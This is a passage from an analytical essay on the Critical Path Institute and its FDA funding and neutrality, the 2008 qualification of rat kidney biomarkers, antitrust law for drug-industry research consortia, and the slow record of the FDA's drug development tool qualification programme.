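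The FDA has renewed the agreement, giving C-Path $2.1 million in fiscal 2024 for a project period that runs to 31 August 2029, according to NIH RePORTER's *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships*. A supplement added $13.4 million in the same year, according to a second entry, NIH RePORTER's *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships* (2024). The federal grants website still lists the renewal as a forecast, the FDA's *Critical Path Public Private Partnerships Clinical Trials Optional* (2023), with a last-updated date of 13 May 2026. But the agency posted that forecast on 30 November 2023, for fiscal 2024, and an earlier copy with matching text carries the 2023 date. The website probably restamped many pages at once, since a different forecast, the FDA's *Collaborations to Enhance Drug Development and Regulatory Science*, also bears the May 2026 date.

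C-Path was the only organisation eligible for the renewal, for which the FDA had forecast a single award of $20 million. The agency holds a separate, open competition for other nonprofit conveners and expects to choose up to three in each of two categories, smaller collaborations and consortia. In that competition, the FDA reviews how each applicant plans to find continuing funds elsewhere if a project will need them. That is sensible for a public agency with a limited budget, but drug companies are an obvious source of those funds.

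The *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025) states that the FDA supplied $20.7 million, or 43%, of C-Path's funding in fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025), and that non-government sources supplied the other $27.3 million. That percentage is based on the audited total of $48.1 million. C-Path's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the same FDA figure but a total revenue of $46.9 million, which would make the FDA's share 44%. C-Path does not explain the difference. Either share is well above the one-third that C-Path had once attributed to all federal grants.

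According to the annual report, C-Path spent $40.2 million that year and had more than 160 staff in the United States and Europe. The report also lists 26 active consortia and programmes and more than 1,600 participating scientists, regulators, clinicians and patient representatives.

### What protects its neutrality?

Barrett (2023), in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, describes a convener's neutrality as making decisions impartially and without bias. C-Path's claim to neutrality rests on several arrangements, some of which have held up better than others.

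C-Path sells no drugs. In 2007 Woosley could say that the institute worked only on the process and did not steer drugs into development. That is less true now that its Translational Therapeutics Accelerator gives grants and advice to academic teams working on particular treatments. The accelerator provided about $2.5 million in 2025, including $1 million for a project in type 1 diabetes, a disease for which C-Path also runs a consortium. The grants are a small part of C-Path's spending, but a consortium member with a rival diabetes treatment could fairly ask whether C-Path now favours the project it funds.

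C-Path gets its money from many sources. In its 2025 accounts, no source other than the FDA brought in more than $12 million, so membership fees provided at most about a quarter of revenue. If many companies share that quarter, no single company can do much damage by leaving. Losing the FDA would do more damage. C-Path had $7.9 million in net assets not set aside by donors or by its own board and committees, enough to replace the FDA's money for less than five months.

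C-Path's board offers weaker protection of its neutrality. Section 566 sets no rules about who may govern a partner organisation. The 15 directors include Ronald Bartek of the Friedreich's Ataxia Research Alliance, which works on a rare inherited disease, and two bioscience executives who have been involved since the 2003 dinner. The annual report lists directors without their employers, so it doesn't show how many have interests in drug companies. It also lists Woodcock and ShaAvhrée Buckman-Garner as "FDA Advisor" to the board. Woodcock signed the 2005 memorandum and its 2015 replacement for the agency, and the 2015 memorandum names Buckman-Garner as the FDA's liaison officer. Advisers do not vote as directors do, but their presence would do little to reassure a company that feared C-Path was an arm of the regulator.

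Companies probably care most about how C-Path handles their data. C-Path holds the data that members contribute, removes details that would identify patients, and protects the source. Kirkpatrick reported that Woosley credited "an exceptional legal agreement" with overcoming worries about whether companies could lawfully share data at all. C-Path now has more than 700,000 individual records. In fiscal 2025 the drug company Takeda made its first major transfer of clinical data to a C-Path consortium on alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disease of the liver and lungs. Two other companies, Kamada and Sanofi, joined the consortium that year. Companies do not have to share such data, so their willingness to do so is better evidence that they trust C-Path than C-Path's own statements. The evidence is still incomplete, because nobody outside the companies knows what they held back.

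Finally, C-Path promises that its funders do not control its results. The 2005 memorandum had no such promise. The 2015 version, FDA's *MOU 225-15-017*, has one sentence assuring the agency, as section 566 requires, that no source of funding will influence the results of partnership projects. The next paragraph states that the memorandum creates no binding, enforceable obligations on either side. If C-Path broke its promise, the FDA could end the memorandum on 30 days' notice or decline to renew C-Path's grant, and the agency must send Congress a yearly report on the partnerships. These put real pressure on C-Path, but the law sets no test for whether a funder has influenced a result and names no one to check.

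The promise also covers only results, and a funder can still shape research by choosing which questions to pay for. According to Kirkpatrick, C-Path takes up a field at the request of a regulator, patient group, company or health association, after examining the need. This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but a question that none of these groups wants answered is unlikely to come up.

### Paid by both sides

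Some critics would say that these safeguards miss the point, because an organisation that depends on both the regulator and the regulated companies is not neutral towards either. The bioethicist Carl Elliott mocked researchers who said they took money from many sources "in order to keep my objectivity", or who kept the corporate share below 40%. Merrill Goozner, who directed a project on integrity in science at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, quoted him with approval in *Conflicts of Interest in the Drug Industry's Relationship with the Government* (2006). Goozner was writing about the FDA and academic medicine and did not mention C-Path, but Elliott's criticism fits its funding model well.

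Goozner's argument about the FDA is more serious. Drug and device companies pay the agency fees for reviewing their products, which then made up a fifth of its funds. The law that set up the drug fees measured the FDA's performance by how quickly it made decisions, and Goozner argued that this had left its work on the safety of drugs already on sale short of resources. If that is right, the FDA and C-Path's industry members do not balance each other, because both want faster development.

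Woosley's political statements support this reading. He told the Flinn Foundation that from outside the agency C-Path could "be advocates for more money into the FDA budget". After he testified to Congress in March 2005, he said the discussion of C-Path had helped people see that the problem lay in drug development and not in drug safety. The FDA held the same position, which was contested a few months after the withdrawal of Vioxx. Mahajan and Gupta raised a related worry in 2010, that partnerships between the FDA and particular drug companies were bound to attract allegations of bias.

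C-Path has a fair reply to some of these criticisms. It makes no binding decisions, since the FDA decides whether to accept a new test and companies decide whether to use it. If a test favoured one company's drugs, the other members of the consortium would have the data and the motive to object. This also answers much of Mahajan and Gupta's concern, since an agreement open to many rivals is harder to skew towards one of them than a private deal between the FDA and a single firm. Even Goozner supported research cooperation between government and industry, as long as government scientists treated all companies even-handedly, but he thought the FDA in particular should stick to judging the products.

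Competition between companies is a weaker safeguard against a bias they all share, because rivals will not police each other over a safety test that is slightly too lenient for everyone. Companies do have some reason to avoid lenient tests, since late failures cost them so much, and C-Path's first successful submission was a set of kidney markers that, by Woosley's account, detected injuries the old tests missed. Patient organisations also take part, six of them by 2010. But people with serious diseases often want new drugs quickly, and C-Path tells them in its annual report that "the true measure of success is getting effective treatments to patients faster". People who might be harmed by a drug that is not yet on sale have no organisation to represent them.

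Barrett raises a different objection. He says C-Path is generally regarded as neutral, but that many people still see its data and funding as centred on the United States. Since 2005, C-Path has added an office in Amsterdam and worked with European and Japanese regulators, but the FDA's share of its budget has grown, which strengthens the objection.

The main protection against a lenient test is therefore the FDA's review, which C-Path does not control. But the agency pays for more than two-fifths of C-Path's work, and FDA scientists advise the consortia as the consortia design their studies. C-Path's neutrality depends a good deal on whether FDA reviewers are willing to reject a test that the FDA's money and advice helped produce.

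## What did the FDA's involvement give rival companies that they could not give each other?

FDA reviewers first had to judge a C-Path consortium's work in 2007, when the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium asked them to accept seven urine markers of kidney damage in rats. The FDA had advised the consortium since its launch, and one of the agency's own laboratories had supplied some of the data. The reviewers found a good deal wrong with the evidence but accepted the markers for a narrow use. Their report helps to separate what depended on the FDA from what the companies could have done alone.

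### Eight companies and one contract

The FDA announced the consortium on 16 March 2006, the day it published the Critical Path Opportunities List. Its press release, reprinted by Drug Discovery Online as *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), mentioned "five of America's largest pharmaceutical companies" but named eight: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. Eight is correct, and Jill Wechsler, the Washington correspondent of Pharmaceutical Executive, gave the same figure. The figure of five may include only the American companies, since GlaxoSmithKline was British and Novartis and Roche were Swiss. SRI International, which had helped found C-Path, also took part. By the 2008 decision, the consortium had 16 drug companies.

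The companies signed one legal agreement. Eight companies sharing data in pairs would have needed 28 separate contracts, and sixteen would have needed 120. According to Wechsler, "dozens of lawyers" had to define an area in which the companies could work together without breaking antitrust law. Woosley's slides show that a coordinating committee then planned the work, a document set its scope, and working groups ran the studies and shared methods and results.

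Each company already had its own laboratory tests for kidney, liver or muscle damage. Under the plan, one company would disclose how its test worked and another would repeat it to see whether the results held up. C-Path would collect and summarise the comparisons and send them to the FDA. The FDA said in its release that a test checked only by its inventor was of limited value to the agency. Rivals could do this checking well because they had the laboratories and no reason to favour each other's results.

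As a compromise, companies could patent testing methods they developed through the consortium but had to give the other members access, according to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006). Wechsler described the members' right as an opportunity to license the technology, which suggests that access might not be free. The terms partly solved the free-rider problem, because a company that stayed out had no such right. But they also created a risk, because the FDA planned to base guidelines on the methods it found reliable. If it had recommended a patented test, the owner could have charged every company outside the consortium for following the agency's advice.

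The FDA advised the consortium but was not a member. It would later have to judge the consortium's results, and membership would have made it a party to the contract under which the companies produced them. The separation was not complete, since the consortium's submission included results from the FDA's own laboratory on one of the seven markers.

### From submission to decision

For decades, companies had looked for kidney damage in animal studies with blood tests for creatinine and urea nitrogen, which often miss early injury. The consortium considered 22 newer markers and had enough data for seven, all of them proteins in urine. Injured kidney cells release one of these proteins, kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1).

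On 15 June 2007 the consortium sent a single package to both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency. Its representatives met scientists from both agencies and the Japanese regulator on 12 July. The reviewers gave them a list of gaps in the evidence, and the consortium made eight further submissions by late November, according to the FDA review team's report, *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009).

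Only two of the sixteen companies had supplied the animal data. Merck had tested 11 compounds that damage the kidney and 9 that do not, and Novartis had tested 8 and 2. The FDA's laboratory added 4 damaging compounds. The results favoured the new markers. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009), KIM-1 scored 0.89 at detecting one kind of kidney damage in the Novartis studies, against 0.72 for creatinine and 0.75 for urea nitrogen. A score of 1 means a perfect test, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

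The companies had done much less cross-checking than they announced in 2006. The three laboratories had tested only two damaging compounds in common, and no harmless ones. KIM-1 was the only new marker all three had measured, and Merck and Novartis had run their KIM-1 tests on different samples.

The pathology was a more serious problem because the consortium judged each marker by whether it agreed with what pathologists saw in slices of the rats' kidneys, and most of those pathologists knew which animals had received the toxic compound. The FDA team asked Merck and Novartis to exchange slides and read each other's. The consortium instead sent 256 slides to a pathologist at SRI, which was independent of the two companies but took part in the consortium. SRI's pathologist used a different grading scale, and the companies had not fully disguised which slides came from which group. Novartis's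 pathologists had graded 57 of the company's slides as normal, and SRI's pathologist agreed on only four. On SRI's readings, KIM-1 and another marker, clusterin, still did better than the old blood tests, though by a smaller margin.

The FDA accepted the seven markers on 14 April 2008, in a letter published as the FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008). (Woosley's slides give the date as 7 April.) Companies could use the markers voluntarily in rat studies, alongside the old tests and the examination of kidney tissue. The consortium had also proposed using five of them in early trials in people, case by case, when animal studies raised concerns. The FDA left that to discussions about individual drugs and declined to qualify any of the markers for routine monitoring of patients. The European agency's committee made its own decision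 on the same submission. It reached a similar conclusion that April and completed its document in January 2009 after a public consultation.

The FDA had helped the project it was reviewing, which raises the question of whether it was too lenient. The reviewers listed the faults in detail and limited the use of the markers accordingly, and a poor marker could do little harm because companies still had to run the standard tests. But the team also wrote that the data were insufficient to evaluate fully how well the markers performed. Janet Woodcock, who signed the 2008 letter, had signed the FDA's memorandum with C-Path in 2005 and promoted the consortium in 2006. Nothing in the review shows that her earlier involvement affected the result, though a company whose own marker the FDA had turned down might have wondered whether it did.

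### What the FDA supplied

Without the FDA, the companies could repeat each other's experiments, but they could not promise each other that the agency would accept a successful test in an application. Sauer, Walker and Porter (2015), in *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, call this assurance "regulatory certainty", and it gave the companies a shared purpose. In the invented example of ten companies and a $30 million test, it raises the chance of acceptance from 30% to 90%, which makes the project worth paying for.

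Sauer and colleagues, who worked at C-Path, also argue that the FDA's and the companies' interests overlap more when developing a safety test than when a company applies to sell a drug. If the FDA approves a drug, the company makes the money and the agency bears part of the blame if the drug harms people, whereas both benefit from a better test. This is a fair explanation of why the FDA could advise a consortium so closely, but it assumes that the test is better, which the reviewers still have to determine.

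The companies gained only limited certainty in 2008. They could use the new markers but could not drop the old ones, so every new test was an added cost. Running the tests was voluntary, but a company that ran them had to submit the results, according to the FDA announcement reprinted in Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. A cautious company could therefore see a more sensitive test as paying to find trouble with its own drug. The main attraction was the longer-term prospect of similar tests in people, which Woodcock said might let doctors stop a drug at the first sign of injury, so that the FDA could approve drugs that kidney damage would otherwise keep off the market. The FDA did not accept a panel of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers until 2018, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*.

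The FDA did less to set the agenda. It used the Opportunities List to tell companies that it wanted better biomarkers, and Woodcock's support made the subject a priority. But the companies had already developed the tests they brought to the consortium, and Merck and Novartis had the most complete data on the kidney. The review team did settle that a marker had to give better information than existing tests, or different information, and that the evidence had to compare the marker and the existing tests with an accepted standard such as tissue examination. Without the FDA, the companies could have argued for years over these requirements.

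The FDA's advice was extensive but came late. The reviewers objected mainly to the design of the companies' studies, which were mostly finished by June 2007, when the agency had been advising the consortium for fifteen months. Blank and colleagues noted that many of the studies were exploratory and designed to learn about drugs, not markers. If the FDA had told the companies in 2006 that pathologists must not know which animals had received the drug, they could easily have planned for it. The FDA was working out its procedure on this first submission, so it may not yet have known what it wanted.

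The companies also learned informally how the review was going. Before the decision, Woosley told the Pink Sheet's *Biomarker qualification* that the FDA's verbal feedback "has been quite positive, so we expect a good read". Such signals help a consortium keep its members paying for the next study, but they make it awkward for the agency to refuse later. That is a reason for it to advise on study design rather than on the likely verdict.

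The FDA's backing also gave the project legitimacy inside the companies, though the evidence for this is indirect. The health secretary, Mike Leavitt, praised the consortium when the government announced it, and a research director could more easily defend a project with that support to a company's board than a private arrangement with seven competitors. The companies did join, but only after dozens of lawyers had worked on the contract, so the FDA's support did not make them less cautious about the law. Legal review was still a problem in 2010, when Geoff Ginsburg told a workshop that collaborations slowed noticeably once they reached the legal department, where people could overvalue patents and overlook the value of the collaboration itself (summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Toward Developing a Cultural, Legal, and Behavioral Framework for Precompetitive Collaboration*, 2011).

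### What antitrust law allows

The lawyers had reason to be cautious, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that the agreement did some good. A private party that wins an antitrust case can ordinarily collect three times its losses.

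Joint research on safety can break these rules. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research and patent-sharing agreement to hold back exhaust pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. Drug companies could do something similar by agreeing that none would adopt a more sensitive toxicity test until all did. They could also use a consortium to shut out a laboratory that sold a competing test.

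The FDA's presence would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices argued that federal officials had known about the programme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by government employees gave the companies no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. In December 2006, nine months after the consortium's launch, Congress exempted certain meetings between the health secretary and makers of countermeasures against bioterrorism and pandemics, but it gave no such exemption to the Critical Path Initiative.

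The companies did have the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993 and renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act covers joint research ventures, including the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, which closely matches the consortium's work.

First, a court may not treat a qualifying research venture as illegal per se. It must apply the rule of reason, weighing the venture's harm to competition against its benefits. Courts were already likely to judge genuine research ventures this way, so the Act mainly made the existing position more certain.

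Second, the Act limits damages for ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement. The notification must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a notice. Suppose a laboratory proves that a consortium illegally shut out its test and cost it $10 million. The laboratory could ordinarily collect $30 million plus legal fees. If the consortium had notified the government and kept to the activities it described, the laboratory could collect only the $10 million, with interest and fees. Neither the FDA's 2006 release nor Wechsler's article mentions a notification by the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. If it did not file one, the rule of reason still applied to its members, but they faced triple damages.

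Third, a venture that defeats a frivolous lawsuit can recover its legal fees from the plaintiff.

The Act does not protect companies in a consortium when they exchange information on costs, sales, prices or marketing that the research does not reasonably require, or when they agree to restrict each other's unrelated research. Lawyers therefore write these limits into the project. MSD, Novartis, Pfizer and Sanofi were among the funders of a joint study of stroke in Ghana. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate predicts incident stroke among Ghanaians*, the companies promised not to discuss prices or marketing strategy for any related product and not to decide together whether any of them would enter or leave a field of medicine.

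A separate doctrine protects companies from antitrust liability when they petition the government together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, and later decisions extended the protection to petitions to agencies and courts. It probably covered the consortium's joint request to the FDA, unless the request was a sham. It would not have covered a private agreement among the members about which tests to use. Courts have disagreed on whether it covers petitions to foreign governments, so the companies could be less sure that their submission to the European agency was protected.

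When the consortium formed, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department had issued in April 2000. The agencies wrote that, absent extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a research collaboration if at least three independent efforts had the assets and incentive to do closely similar research. A consortium of sixteen large drug companies might not have met that condition, since it included many of the companies best able to do such research. Failing to meet it would not have made the consortium illegal, but the companies would have had to rely on the ordinary rule of reason.

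The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, by a vote of 3 to 2 at the FTC. They argued that the document was out of date on case law and on technologies such as artificial intelligence, and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. They issued no replacement at the time. The current version of their narrower guidelines on licensing intellectual property dates from January 2017, according to *Competition in human genetic technologies*. A consortium can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed project. The withdrawal removed a convenient reference for lawyers but no legal protection, because the guidelines never bound courts or private plaintiffs.

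| Source of comfort | What it gives a research consortium | Law or reassurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason under the 1984 Act | A court must weigh benefits against harms | Law, with or without the FDA |
| Limit on damages | Actual losses instead of three times the losses | Law, if the consortium notifies the government |
| Petitioning protection | Cover for a genuine joint request to an agency | Law, but only for the request |
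| 2000 guidelines | A statement of when the agencies would probably not sue | Reassurance, withdrawn in 2024 |
| The FDA's presence as adviser | Evidence of a legitimate purpose | Reassurance |

The antitrust reassurance has some practical value. A court applying the rule of reason considers why competitors were meeting, and an agenda the FDA helped shape is good evidence that they were working on safety. Executives are also less likely to discuss prices with government scientists in the room. But a consortium with careful minutes and its own antitrust lawyer can get much of the same benefit without the FDA.

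### Consortia that relied less on the FDA

Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid (2010) went further in *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science*, claiming that the drug industry showed no willingness to share data or knowledge until the FDA launched the Critical Path Initiative in 2004. Woosley, a founder of C-Path, and Federico Goodsaid, who had been on the FDA team that reviewed the kidney markers, both had a stake in the initiative's reputation. Their claim is also too strong, because in 1999 a group of large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, formed the SNP Consortium to map common genetic variations and publish them for anyone to use. They did not need the FDA, because a map of genetic variation is useful to a company whether or not a regulator accepts it.

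The International Serious Adverse Events Consortium is a closer comparison because it studies drug safety. It looks for gene variants that make some people likely to have dangerous immune reactions to a drug. Its support came from the Wellcome Trust and nine drug companies, although Fierce Biotech's headline, *FDA teams with pharma to find markers for adverse drug events*, gave the FDA a leading role. The companies included Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which were also founding members of C-Path's consortium. Woodcock applauded the work and called the genetics of such reactions a top FDA priority. Outside researchers could apply to use the results through a controlled database.

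So rivals will share safety research even when the FDA offers little more than encouragement. This weakens the idea that companies need the agency to take part as legal cover, since these companies faced the same antitrust law. The test is imperfect because the FDA did encourage the project. The research also required less of the companies than a study of failed compounds would, since the reactions it studied had already occurred in patients, often to drugs that were on sale and had dangers doctors knew about.

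Some companies have gone further without any regulator. The Institute of Medicine's *Frameworks for Collaboration* (2011) describes a University of Michigan project, partly funded by Bristol-Myers Squibb, Pfizer and Takeda, to identify the small molecules in human blood plasma. It took about a year and a half to set up, and its organiser, Christopher Beecher, said that universities had caused more difficulty than the drug companies. To prevent patent disputes, the project studied only normal plasma and avoided biomarkers. C-Path's companies did work on biomarkers, after agreeing on patent terms in advance. The prospect of FDA acceptance probably made that harder negotiation worth the trouble.

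The Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI) is the best test of what the FDA added to the kidney project, because HESI did nearly the same work. HESI is a nonprofit that organises research by companies, universities and government scientists, and it existed long before C-Path. Its members' studies of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm contributed to an international testing guideline that regulators and industry agreed in 2005, according to *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*. HESI then studied urine markers in the same two strains of rat that Merck and Novartis had used. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion ILSI/HESI Submission of Novel Renal Biomarkers for Toxicity* (2010) records that HESI used a staining method to check where the damage was. One of the FDA's complaints about the C-Path consortium's package was that it lacked such evidence.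 The FDA and the European agency qualified HESI's markers in 2010.

HESI brought companies together without the Critical Path Initiative, and its evidence was better in at least one respect, but it still needed a regulator to rule on that evidence. The C-Path consortium had already taken the first such submission through both agencies, when neither had a settled procedure. HESI made its submission two years later, when companies could see that the agencies would give an answer.

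## What is FDA qualification of a drug development tool, and how well has it worked?

C-Path's consortium and HESI both wanted the FDA to rule on a test once, for every company and every drug. The FDA calls such a ruling qualification, a formal conclusion that developers can rely on a drug development tool for a stated purpose in any drug programme. The FDA started qualifying biomarkers in 2007, when it received the kidney markers, and Congress wrote a qualification procedure into law in 2016. On 1 January 2026 the FDA's website showed 151 projects in development and 20 qualified tools, 11 of them biomarkers, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.

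### One tool, any drug

The FDA qualifies a tool only for a stated purpose and set of conditions, called its context of use. The 2008 decision on the kidney markers, for example, covered rat studies and left each company to make its own case for using them in patients. The context of use also determines how much evidence the FDA wants. If a marker only helps researchers choose patients for a trial, a mistake does limited harm, because the trial still measures whether the drug works. A mistaken surrogate endpoint could lead the agency to approve an ineffective drug.

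Applicants often have to accept a narrower qualification than they wanted. *Regulatory Science Framework of Drug Development Tools* (Bauer, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), written by C-Path employees, describes C-Path's work on polycystic kidney disease, an inherited illness in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. A patient group, the PKD Foundation, began talking to the FDA in 2007 about using total kidney volume to track the disease. Companies and researchers hoped to qualify it as a surrogate endpoint but lacked the clinical trial data to support this. Patient registries and observational studies could, however, show that people with larger kidneys were likely to get worse sooner. It took about a year to put those records into one format, which meant reconciling five sets of forms with more than 1,200 data items. In September 2016 the FDA qualified kidney volume for choosing trial participants.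 Later, with trial data from the drug tolvaptan, it accepted the measure as a "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoint, a weaker category that can support an accelerated approval.

Most new biomarkers never go through qualification, because companies instead ask the reviewers of a single drug to accept them. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) compares the two routes. A company that uses its own drug application gets an answer on the drug's timetable, but it bears the whole cost and the answer applies only to that drug. A competitor can read in the FDA's published review that the agency accepted the marker, but it does not get the data and cannot assume that its own reviewers will agree. Once a tool is qualified, a company should be able to cite the qualification instead of justifying the tool again, as long as it uses the tool within the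 context of use.

The FDA can also promote work on a tool without deciding whether to qualify it. It can issue a letter of support to encourage researchers to study the tool further, or discuss the science informally with a consortium.

### Three steps and a public record

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016, added section 507 to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps of the resulting qualification procedure and the targets the FDA set for itself in 2020 guidance.

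1. The applicant sends a letter of intent, which proposes a tool and a context of use. The FDA aims to answer within three months.
2. If the FDA accepts the letter, the applicant submits a qualification plan describing how it will study and validate the tool. The FDA aims to answer within six months.
3. The applicant carries out the plan and submits a full qualification package containing the evidence. The FDA aims to decide within ten months.

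The agency checks that each submission is complete before reviewing it, and the guidance sets no target time for this check. Applicants pay no fee and have no deadlines.

The plan guards against late objections to study design, which were the main problem in the kidney project. An applicant who now proposes to let pathologists know which animals received the drug can learn of the objection before paying for the study.

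The FDA also lists projects in a public, searchable database with the stage each has reached, though Friends of Cancer Research complains that the posted documents are incomplete and often only executive summaries. Once the FDA qualifies a tool, any drug developer may use it, regardless of who paid for the evidence.

Congress did little to make the procedure run on time. According to Friends of Cancer Research, section 507 lets the FDA give priority to submissions on public health grounds but comes with no dedicated money or performance commitments. The FDA sets its own targets, and the law does not hold the agency to them.

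### Where the biomarkers got stuck

*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examined how far each biomarker project in the FDA's database had gone by 1 July 2025 and, where the database gave dates, how long each step had taken. Of the 99 projects listed, the FDA had accepted 61. Thirty of these were still at the letter of intent, 18 had reached the qualification plan, and five were older projects in transition from the previous procedure. Only eight had ended in a qualified biomarker. The FDA had reviewed all eight under the procedure it used before section 507, and it had qualified the last in 2018.

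The table compares the FDA's targets with the median times that Collins and colleagues found for biomarkers. It also gives the averages that Yang and colleagues found for clinical outcome assessments, which measure how a patient feels or functions and are mostly questionnaires.

| Step | FDA target | Biomarkers (median) | Outcome assessments (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews letter of intent | 3 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
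| Applicant prepares plan | None | 32 months | Not measured |
| FDA reviews plan | 6 months | 14 months | 8.4 months |
| FDA reviews full package | 10 months | No dates available | 12.5 months |

The last two columns differ partly because Collins and colleagues counted from the day the applicant submitted a document, while Yang and colleagues counted from the day the FDA judged it complete. The FDA took 76 days on average to check a plan for completeness. The two papers also differ slightly on the target for reviewing a plan. Collins and colleagues wrote that the median review ran seven months over, which implies a target of seven months, while Yang and colleagues give the guidance figure as six.

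The FDA was late, but it did not cause most of the delay. Adding up the biomarker medians gives a rough total of 52 months from letter of intent to a decision on the plan, and applicants spent 32 of those months writing the plan. If the FDA had met both targets, the total would have fallen by 11 months, or about a fifth. The FDA may also have caused some of the 32 months, since applicants who do not know what evidence it will want take longer to write a plan. The 32 months underestimates the usual wait, because it covers only the 16 projects that had submitted a plan and had usable dates, and excludes projects that had been stuck at the first step for years.

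Reviews of letters of intent have become slower. The median review time was 5.1 months for the 31 projects submitted before the 2020 guidance and 13.4 months for the 12 submitted after it. The later group is small, but a guidance document with targets should have made reviews faster.

Surrogate endpoints were the hardest to qualify. Only five of the 61 projects proposed one. Four of them completed a plan, which took a median of 47 months to write, and the FDA had not qualified any of the five by July 2025.

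That changed within months. In November and December 2025 the FDA qualified three biomarkers, its first since 2018:

- glutamate dehydrogenase, measured in blood serum, as a sign that a drug is injuring the liver
- AIM-NASH, an AI system from the company PathAI that scores liver tissue from patients with a fatty liver disease
- bone mineral density, as a surrogate for fractures in trials of osteoporosis drugs

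Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint the programme qualified, though Pink Sheet reported that the final decision came almost a year later than expected. The programme qualified three tools in two months after qualifying none in seven years. The procedure may have started to work, or several old projects may have happened to finish together. The total number of qualified tools was still 11 when AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* reported on the programme in May 2026.

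### Qualified, but for what?

A count of qualified tools does not show whether companies use them. Yang and colleagues at the drug company Genentech checked whether companies use qualified outcome assessments. They found 86 outcome assessments in the FDA's programme on 10 October 2024. The FDA had qualified seven, after an average of six years, and had turned one down at the last step. The team then searched for the seven in the FDA's published approval documents.

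Reviewers had used three of the seven qualified assessments to weigh the benefits and risks of 11 medicines. None of the 11 had a qualified assessment as its primary endpoint, the main measure of whether a trial succeeds. Only one assessment, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, appeared in any drug's label.

Even these figures make the programme look more successful than it has been. The Kansas City questionnaire accounts for eight of the 11 medicines, and Yang and colleagues report that four of those eight used it before the FDA qualified it in April 2020. Researchers had published the questionnaire in 2000, and reviewers were considering its results by 2003, so qualification confirmed a tool that companies and reviewers already knew.

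The wording of the FDA's decisions helps explain the low use. In its letters, the FDA qualified the assessments as "measures", generally for exploratory use, and said they needed more development. When a company working on a drug for chronic lung disease asked to use a qualified questionnaire as a secondary endpoint, the FDA told it that the questionnaire was better suited to exploratory analysis. The drug's label eventually cited a different questionnaire, which the FDA had never qualified. By contrast, the FDA's device centre, which runs its own qualification programme, qualified the Kansas City questionnaire as a primary or secondary endpoint for device trials.

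C-Path submitted 19 of the 86 assessments, more than any other applicant, and four of the seven that the FDA qualified. The four cover asthma, depression, lung cancer and irritable bowel syndrome. Each took five and a half to eight and a half years to qualify, and none had figured in a drug approval by the time of the study. This may be partly because the FDA qualified them between 2017 and 2020, so a trial designed around one could easily still have been running in 2024. But a company choosing endpoints would also have had little reason to pick a questionnaire that the FDA had qualified only for exploratory use.

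The same doubt applies to biomarkers. Members of the working group behind the Friends of Cancer Research paper were unsure whether the reviewers of a particular drug would accept a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. If companies expect to have to justify a qualified biomarker again, they lose most of their reason to pay for qualification.

### Who pays for a tool that everyone can use?

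Qualification doesn't solve the free-rider problem, because competitors that paid nothing can use the tool too, and delay further weakens the incentive to pay. In the invented example of ten companies and a $30 million kidney test, each company pays $3 million and, at even odds, expects to save $4 million. If the companies pay at the start but get the FDA's answer six years later, those savings are worth only about $2.3 million today to a company that wants a 10% yearly return, so the project loses money.

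Suppose each company could instead submit the test to the reviewers of its own drug for $3.5 million, with the same odds and an almost immediate answer. It would expect to come out $500,000 ahead. Sharing would be the better deal if both routes took equally long, but because the shared route means a six-year wait, all ten companies submit the test separately. Together they spend $35 million, and an eleventh company has to start from the beginning.

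Companies submitted only 13 of the 86 outcome assessments, while public-private partnerships submitted 37 and academics 36. Michael Montalto, who took AIM-NASH through most of its five-year qualification at PathAI and now works at the drug company Amgen, told a February 2026 meeting that drug companies "aren't in the business of developing drug development tools". He said that diagnostics firms are, but that they cannot be sure a tool will have a market five years later, when the technology may have changed.

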